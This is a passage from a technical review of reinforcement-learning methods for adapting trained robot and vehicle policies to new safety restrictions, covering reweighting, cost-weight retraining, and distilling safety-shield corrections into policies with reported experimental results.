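The method's main strength is that it can tolerate a useless second distribution. With an untrained $\rho$, the average return was 1,500, compared with 1,411 for the frozen policy and 164 when the researchers simply averaged the two distributions. But when they added noise to a trained $\rho$, the return fell to 640, less than half that of the frozen policy. The noisy network may have assigned high certainty to bad actions, and weighting by certainty offers little protection against that.

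Reweighting also has trouble reversing a confident choice. The delivery robot's base policy makes left 19 times as likely as right. For the robot to choose right half the time, $\rho$ must make right 19 times as likely as left when $\alpha = 0.5$, and about 320 billion times as likely when $\alpha = 0.9$. If the base policy gives an action zero probability, reweighting cannot make that action possible, whatever $\rho$ is. A residual on continuous actions can produce actions the base policy never takes, as long as the required correction is within the residual's bound.

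### Changing only the costs

Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, adapt an agent by separating what it will encounter from how good or bad that is. For each action, a network estimates $M(s,a)$, the discounted total of the features the agent can expect to meet from then on. Features are numbers that describe a state and an action. Expected reward and expected cost are then simple weighted sums:

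$$Q(s,a) = M(s,a)\cdot w_r, \qquad K(s,a) = M(s,a)\cdot w_c$$

The agent picks the action with the highest $Q - \lambda K$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ determines how strongly it avoids costs. When the costs change, the weights $w_c$ can change while the main network stays fixed.

For the delivery robot, using the shortcut would have a cost of 1 and everything else would have a cost of 0. The old policy takes the shortcut 98% of the time after going left, so going left is worth $9.84 - 0.98\lambda$, compared with 6 for going right. The robot therefore goes right once $\lambda$ exceeds about 3.9, and it doesn't need to make any new deliveries to learn this.

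This works only if the old predictions are still a good guide. If the right-hand corridor were worth just 1.5, the robot should go left and take the detour for 2. With $\lambda = 10$, however, it would value going left at 0.04, because $M$ still predicts that it will take the shortcut, and so it would go right. To fix this, the network has to learn new predictions for a policy that takes the detour.

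In the experiment, an agent crossed a simulated maze while avoiding a diamond-shaped area. Each step in that area cost 1, and the agent could spend up to 5 per episode. After 500,000 training steps and a test phase, Girstl and colleagues replaced the diamond with a large square and adapted the agent in three stages:

1. They retrained only the reward and cost weights. The cost weights are 128 numbers, and their schedule set aside no extra environment steps for this stage.
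2. They adjusted $\lambda$ over 100,000 steps.
3. They trained the whole network for another 100,000 steps.

The agent began to avoid the square after only the first stage. It also found a route in a harder test that swapped the allowed and forbidden areas, apart from small connections at the start and the goal. Continuing through the later stages tended to help agents whose feature network had first trained on random observations from the maze, but could make the others worse. The other agents had seen little of the areas they used to avoid, so their features described those areas poorly.

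Girstl and colleagues warn that some layouts are harder than others, so the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal within its cost budget can't be compared across layouts. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the recoverable loss each stage recovered.

This flexibility can also reduce ordinary performance. In a one-room maze with fixed costs, the agent reached the goal within its budget about 3,800 times during training, compared with 8,200 for a similar agent that learned action values directly. But in a two-room maze, it succeeded about 2,100 times, compared with 98 for the other agent. The method currently handles only discrete actions, and a budget of 5 still permits some forbidden steps, so a strict ban would require adding a shield. Developers have to build the agent this way from the start, because an ordinary trained policy doesn't contain the predictions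 $M$.

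## Copying the shield's corrections into the policy

Every time a shield intervenes, it computes an action that obeys the restriction. Distillation uses these actions as training examples, so that the policy learns to propose them itself. In the simplest procedure, the operator:

1. runs the policy behind the shield, and records the state, the proposed action and the executed action at every step
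2. trains the policy by supervised learning to propose the executed action in each recorded state
3. runs the new policy behind the shield, adds the new records to the old ones, and trains again
4. stops when the shield no longer intervenes, or after a set number of rounds

Step 3 matters because the new policy reaches states that the old records don't cover. Suppose a copy makes a mistake in one step out of 1,000 and never recovers, because the mistake takes it into unfamiliar states. In an episode of 100 steps, it then spends about five steps off course on average. If it recovered at once, the average would be 0.1 steps. The copy learns to recover by training on examples from the states it reaches. This approach is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation.

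Some operators keep the shield and only want it to intervene less often, so a bad proposal just causes another intervention. Others want to switch the shield off. A bad proposal can then cause an accident, so the updated policy has to act safely in every state it might reach.

Just copying the shield's corrections doesn't recover lost return, because a policy that perfectly reproduces the shielded episodes earns only what the shielded policy earned. Methods that improve performance add something else, such as a reward or a preference for the base policy's behaviour.

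### Repair with the least departure from the old policy

In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea of using a shield's interventions to repair a policy. They assume the operator has the policy's parameters but not its training data or reward function.

The shield first simulates the policy several steps ahead and does nothing if the simulated path is safe. Otherwise, a solver checks whether any safe continuation exists after the proposed action. If none does, the solver substitutes an action that has one. The solver accepts any safe continuation, even an inefficient one, so a policy trained on the shield's corrections can learn inefficient behavior.

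Zhou and colleagues call the four-step procedure above naive repair. One weakness is that, from the second round on, the recorded actions come from the new policy wherever the shield doesn't intervene. If training has slightly shifted the steering in a harmless state, the shifted action becomes the target for the next round, and nothing corrects it towards the base policy's action.

They also derive a limit on the extra cost that interventions can cause, assuming the base policy was optimal and each step costs between 0 and 1. Their limit grows with the square of the episode length $H$ if many episodes contain three or more interventions. A simpler argument gives a tighter limit. An episode without interventions costs the same as before, and any other episode costs at most $H$ more. If a share $\epsilon_1$ of episodes contain an intervention, the average extra cost is therefore at most $\epsilon_1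 H$.

Their improved method looks for the safe policy that departs least from the base policy. With $\phi$ for the shield, the problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\lVert \pi_\theta(s)-\pi_0(s)\rVert^2\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \phi(s,\pi_\theta(s))=\pi_\theta(s)\ \text{ for all } s$$

The constraint means that the shield would never have to intervene. Solving this directly is hard because a change in the parameters also changes which states the policy visits. Zhou and colleagues therefore adjust recorded runs and then train on them:

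1. Naive repair continues until the policy needs no interventions, which provides a set of safe runs.
2. A solver shifts the states and actions of these runs slightly, to bring the actions closer to what the base policy would do. The shifted runs must stay safe and obey an approximate model of the machine.
3. The policy trains on the shifted runs.
4. The process repeats until the departure from the base policy stops shrinking.

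Step 2 needs safe runs to start from, because then it always has at least one solution, which is to change nothing.

This method can sometimes recover lost return without using the reward. Zhou and colleagues derive their objective by looking for the safe runs that the base policy was most likely to produce. The delivery robot's base policy goes right in 5% of deliveries and takes the left-hand detour in only 1.9%, so the most likely safe runs go right. A repair that found them would recover the whole 3.8. But the robot that goes right once in 1,000 deliveries takes the detour in 2.0%, so the same objective favours the detour and a return of 2. A solver that makes only small changes might also fail to find a different route.

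### A mountain car and an icy roundabout

Zhou and colleagues first tested their method on a simulated car with a weak engine that has to climb out of a valley. The base policy took an average of 83.8 steps. They then added a rule that the car must not exceed a certain speed at the top. The base policy broke this rule in every run they plotted. The rule is close to a new action restriction, but it limits the car's speed and not its actions directly.

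Naive repair produced a policy that needed 89.3 steps, of which the new rule added 5.5. The policy that departed least from the original needed 84.9, of which the rule added 1.1. It obeyed the rule in every run and caused no interventions. The study doesn't report how many steps the unchanged policy took behind the shield, so we can't calculate what share of the loss was recovered.

The second test used CARLA, a driving simulator. The base policy had learned from a human driver to hold 8 m/s in the middle of the lane. Zhou and colleagues put a frictionless patch on a roundabout, and the shield had to bring the car back into its lane within five seconds of leaving it. The patch changed the environment but not the set of actions available to the car.

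| Policy | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from lane centre (m) | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no ice | 8.0 | 7.1 | 0.27 | 396 |
| Base policy on ice, no shield | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 420 |
| Base policy on ice, with shield | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 454 |
| After naive repair | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 440 |
| After repair with least departure | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 | 413 |

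The ice and the shield together added 58 steps. Repair with the least departure removed 41 of them (71%), and naive repair removed 14 (24%). Some of the 58 are probably unavoidable on ice, in which case both methods removed a larger share of the avoidable steps. Naive repair did slightly better than the shielded policy it copied, perhaps because a single network drives more smoothly than two controllers that keep taking over from each other.

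The shield stopped intervening after five rounds of naive repair, of ten runs each. The other method then ran for 25 more rounds. Zhou and colleagues don't say how often the shield had intervened before the repair.

Fewer interventions also reduce computation. The network chose an action in 0.0003 seconds, while the shield's solver took 0.39 seconds on average, 13 times the 0.03 seconds between actions. A solver that slow couldn't correct a real car's actions in time, so the policy would have to avoid triggering it.

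In a small test of capability erosion, the researchers removed the ice. The policy from naive repair still steered inwards where the patch had been and briefly crossed the inner edge of the lane, while the policy with the least departure stayed in the middle. Zhou and colleagues plot the paths but give no numerical results.

### Later repair methods

Several later methods skip the new runs and change the network's parameters directly. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) and *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) adjust a single layer until the outputs obey a rule on a chosen set of inputs, while keeping the training loss as low as possible. This guarantees that the rule holds for those inputs, but the calculation becomes hard for robots with many inputs.

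*Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that can change several layers and also restrict an action's consequences, such as collisions. A second network predicts these consequences, and training penalises predicted violations as well as departures from the old policy. In a simulated hospital, this raised the share of trips in which a robot reached its goal from 68.7% to 98.1%. The collision predictor needed three hours of random driving. Two safe reinforcement learning methods started from the same policy and reached only 72–78% after three hours. They needed 18 to 30 hours to get above 90%, although they kept the robot at a safe distance slightly more often.

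Majd and colleagues also repaired the controller of a real lower-leg prosthesis and measured how much its predictions worsened in situations that were already safe. Limiting the ankle's speed raised the error in predicted ankle angles by 7% in those situations. Limiting heel pressure raised it by 2% if the controller received pressure-sensor data and by 30% if it didn't. Staying close to the old policy therefore reduced side effects without removing them. The walking trials had only one participant.

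Other work requires the repair to preserve existing behavior. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (2023) requires the new controller to succeed from every starting state where the old one did. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) leaves most of the controller unchanged. The controller divides the possible states into cells and assigns one action to each cell. A program calculates which states the machine could reach. If any of them is unsafe, the program works backwards to a step early enough for a different action to help, then changes only the cells involved.

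This approach can make a car brake long before it reaches the danger, which a shield that only blocks the last action can't do. It works for controllers that a designer can convert exactly into logic circuits, and it needs a model of the machine. Leaving the other cells unchanged doesn't guarantee the old return, because a new action in one cell can lead the machine through different cells afterwards.

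Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, propose replacing computationally intensive simulation with a learned estimate of safety, but haven't tested it. They warn that the policy may return to an old fault once the estimate no longer classifies it as unsafe. Keeping earlier unsafe runs in the training data prevents this, and it makes sense to keep old records when copying a shield for the same reason.

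### A robot team that learns to fly without its filter

The copy has to be much better if the shield will be switched off. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* studies this problem with teams of robots that cross a small arena with obstacles. During training, a central filter corrects the whole team's actions together. It must account for every pair of robots, which is 3 pairs for a team of 3 and 190 for a team of 20.

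The filter keeps these robots apart, so the recorded data contains no states in which two robots are about to collide, however long the robots train. Once the filter is off, a small error can bring them into such a state, and the policy has no example of what to do there. Running the policy without the filter to collect those examples would cause the collisions that the filter is meant to prevent.

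The filter is a calculation, though, so a training program can also apply it to made-up states. At each update, the program assembles 256 states. In 40% of them, it places robots within 60 cm of an obstacle, a wall or another robot and points them towards it. Another 30% are recorded states, and the last 30% are recorded states with random shifts.

In each state $x$, a simple hand-written controller proposes an action $u_{\text{ref}}(x)$ that heads for the goal, and the filter $\phi$ corrects it. The policy then learns to reproduce the result by minimising

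$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\lVert \pi(x)-y(x)\rVert^2\right],\qquad y(x)=\phi\big(x,u_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

The policy also learns from reward by copying executed actions, weighted as described earlier. After training, each robot acts alone. In the local-sensing version, it uses only what it detects within about 3 metres, while the filter had access to everything in the arena.

The local-sensing policies had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes without a filter, with one or three robots and two or four obstacles. CBF-RL, which instead rewards safer actions, collided in up to 44% of episodes in the same settings. It did nearly as well as distillation with a single robot, but with three robots and four obstacles it reached few goals or none, because its reward discourages approaching anything and every route through a crowded crossing passes close to something.

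Policies with a view of the whole arena did worse than those with local sensing, colliding in 7–8% of episodes in the hardest setting. Their robots tried to squeeze through narrow gaps, while robots with local-sensing policies waited. Because of this waiting, 5–7% of the robots failed to reach their goals in that setting, but even with the filter on, only about 95% of robots reached theirs.

### Which part of the method prevents collisions

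The researchers then removed parts of the method. In the table, "filter queries" means training on the filter's outputs in the made-up and recorded states. SAC (soft actor-critic) is a standard algorithm that trains a policy together with a network that estimates action values. All the policies were trained with three robots and tested without a filter.

| Training | Collisions, 3 robots | Goals reached, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots | Goals reached, 16 robots |
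|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter queries and weighted copying | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% | 99.6% |
| Filter queries only | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
| Weighted copying only | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Filter queries and SAC | 0% | 95.4% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
| SAC only | 98.3% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |

SAC alone fails because of action aliasing, in which the filter hides the consequences of the policy's unsafe proposals. Copying the executed actions avoids most of this problem and reduces collisions to 8.0%. But with 16 robots, the policy trained this way collides in every episode because the records contain no crowds. Every version with filter queries does far better.

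Learning from reward added little with three robots. The policy that only copied the filter reached almost as many goals as the full method, so the hand-written controller must already have been good at this task. Learning from reward helped more with the larger team, where it raised the share of goals reached from 92.6% to 99.6%.

The balance between reward and copying determines how well safety extends to larger teams. Doubling the weight on filter queries cut collisions among 16 robots from 7.0% to 1.3% without reducing the goals reached. Reducing the weight to a fifth let three robots reach 97.9% of their goals without collisions, but 16 robots collided in 36% of episodes.

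For a team of 20 robots, the joint filter takes 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time available, while the policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot. The policy runs with or without the filter, so removing the filter saves 16.9 milliseconds. With three robots, the filter takes only 0.3 milliseconds, so removing it saves little time. Even then, a joint filter requires communication, because it needs every robot's position and proposed action.

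The researchers also flew three or five real Crazyflie drones without a filter. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. In the other flight, two drones met in a narrow opening and the policy steered them into each other.

### From copying errors to collisions

The same study proves how accurate the copy has to be. Let $h$ be a robot's distance from an obstacle beyond a safety margin $\rho$. Like the filter in the driving study, this one limits how fast $h$ can shrink, in this case to $\alpha h$ per second. Write $\nu(x)$ for the amount by which the policy breaks this rule in state $x$. Then

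$$\nu(x) \le k\,\lVert \pi(x)-y(x)\rVert + \epsilon(x)$$

where $k$ is 1 for obstacles and walls and $\sqrt{2}$ for pairs of robots. The last term, $\epsilon(x)$, is the amount by which the filter's own answer breaks the rule, and it is zero wherever the filter can fully obey it.

A robot that starts outside the margin never collides if $\nu$ always stays below $\alpha\rho$. Small errors don't build up, because once the robot is inside the margin, the rule requires it to move away. In the experiments, $\alpha$ was 3 and the obstacle margin $\rho$ was 7.5 cm, so a robot never hits an obstacle if its velocity always stays within 0.225 m/s of the filter's output.

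Training can't ensure this in every state, because it only reduces the average error over the states it uses. The study therefore adds a coverage assumption, which says that no group of states is more than $C$ times as common in deployment as in the filter queries. The probability of hitting a given obstacle at a given step is then at most

$$\frac{C\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nu^2\right]}{(\alpha\rho)^2}$$

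For policies with five robots and four obstacles, the typical size of $\nu$ was 0.05 m/s and $C$ was at most 0.83 for obstacles, so the formula gives about 4% per step. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, so this doesn't guarantee anything about a whole episode. With those policies, the robots collided in only 0.7% of episodes.

These results cover robots that set their velocity directly. For robots that set their acceleration, as in the table above and in the real flights, the proof needs an extra term that can use up most of the margin. The researchers therefore relied on tests for those robots.

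The coverage assumption also explains why larger teams collide more. When the five-robot policies ran with 16 robots, they encountered crowded states that the filter queries hadn't included. The typical violation more than tripled, to 0.17 m/s, and collisions rose to 16.3% of episodes. An operator who copies a shield's corrections into a policy faces the same problem in any state the machine might reach without the shield.

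All of these policies started from random parameters, so the study doesn't show how well filter queries repair a policy that is already in use. To adapt a deployed policy, an operator could replace the hand-written controller with the base policy, making the target $\phi(x,\pi_0(x))$. The target would then match the old behaviour wherever the shield accepts the base policy's proposal. Training on these targets still wouldn't teach the machine to choose a better route earlier.

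### Alternating imitation and safety steps

A policy that learns only from safe examples can still be unsafe. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* shows this with a simulated racing car that learned from an expert controller. The expert drove fast but broke the track limits in about a quarter of test episodes, and in none when a filter was on. All the learned policies in the table drive without a filter.

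| Driver | Episodes with a violation | Lap time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 25.8% | 5.171 |
| Expert with filter | 0% | 5.219 |
| Imitation of the expert | 15.3% | 5.144 |
| Imitation of the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 |
| Imitation with a safety penalty, best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 |
| Alternating steps | 1.0% | 5.139 |

The last method, proposed in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, first takes one training step towards the expert's actions, then one to eight steps towards the filter's corrections of the policy's own proposals. It takes more of these correction steps later in training, and the filter recalculates its corrections before each step.

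Violations rose from 1.0% to 6.1% when the corrections were kept fixed instead of being recalculated. A network with limited capacity may not be able to reproduce fixed targets exactly, so further training on them can leave some actions outside the limits. With recalculated corrections, the policy's actions only need to fall anywhere inside the limits.

The method still requires choosing a weight that scales the safety steps. Violations occurred in 13% of episodes at weights of 1 or less and in 1% at weights of 10 or more, while lap times hardly changed. When a safety penalty replaced the separate safety steps, raising its weight from 0.1 to 10 made the car slower and less safe.

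Much of the benefit came from the data. In each round, the learner drove part of the way and the expert labelled the states it reached, so a safer learner collected different examples. The researchers took the final records from runs with alternating steps and trained new policies on them from scratch with plain imitation. These policies had violations in 3.6% of episodes, compared with 30.6% for policies trained on records from plain imitation runs. The proof behind the method covers only the states in the training data, and the paper recommends keeping a filter as a fallback.

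These racing policies also started from random parameters. If the base policy replaced the expert, the imitation steps would preserve the old behaviour and the safety steps would teach the new restriction. This would be close to finding the repair that departs least from the base policy, without needing a solver that shifts whole runs.

### Examples from tasks the restriction doesn't affect

Training a policy to copy the shield's corrections changes its behaviour in every state, not only those in the training data, because the policy uses the same parameters for all of them. In the racing study, the filter corrected only 6–7.5% of the states used for the safety steps, but 88–95% of the squared change in the policy's output occurred in states that needed no correction.

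An operator can limit the damage by adding examples of the base policy at work in tasks that the restriction doesn't affect. The training objective then has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D_R}\left[\lVert \pi(s)-\phi(s,\pi_0(s))\rVert^2\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D_U}\left[\lVert \pi(s)-\pi_0(s)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $D_R$ contains states from the restricted task, $D_U$ contains states from unaffected tasks, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The second part resembles the imitation penalty that preserved old skills in Montezuma's Revenge. These examples are easy to generate because the operator still has the base policy and can query it in any state. The data must include the unaffected tasks, or the copy may behave like the delivery robot that took the detour even in the second building.

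As with the delivery robot's two buildings, these examples help little if the policy's inputs don't show where the restriction applies. Suppose a car should steer at 20 degrees on one site and 30 degrees on another, but its policy receives the same inputs on both. With equal numbers of examples from each site, supervised learning trains the policy to steer at 25 degrees, which exceeds the first site's limit and is too little for the second.

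Too many ordinary examples can keep the policy from learning the corrections. If the shield changes the steering by 10 degrees in 1% of steps, a policy that ignores every correction has a mean squared error of 1. A policy that is wrong by 1 degree everywhere has the same error, so removing small inaccuracies reduces the error as much as learning the restriction does. The robot-team study gives the steps with the largest corrections up to six times the usual weight.

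Another way to protect the base policy is to copy the shield into a separate network. Yoo, Lee and colleagues did this in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) for a wheeled robot that uses a camera to navigate around walls and a moving person. Their original filter needs exact positions, which only the simulator provides. The learned filter receives camera images, the robot's speed and the policy's proposed action, and outputs a safe action.

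Because interventions are rare, such a network can reach a low training error by passing every proposal through unchanged. Yoo and colleagues countered this by also training the image-processing part of the network to detect whether the person is in view. To show the network more of the boundary between safe and unsafe actions, they changed the proposals in recorded states and asked the original filter to correct them, which increased the data from 1.5 million to 12 million examples per location. They also recorded runs with and without the filter, using three navigation policies.

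In simulation, the robot avoided collisions in 53.0% of trials without a filter, 86.1% with the learned filter and 91.5% with the original filter. The changed proposals helped only when combined with data from all three policies. Used alone, they lowered the collision-free rate from 83.6% to 81.6%. In 180 trials on a real robot, the learned filter raised the share of successful trips from 41% to 69%.

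The navigation policies stayed unchanged, so an operator can restore their old behaviour by switching the filter off. While it is on, the filter can still change actions that were already safe and, like any learned filter, miss unsafe ones.
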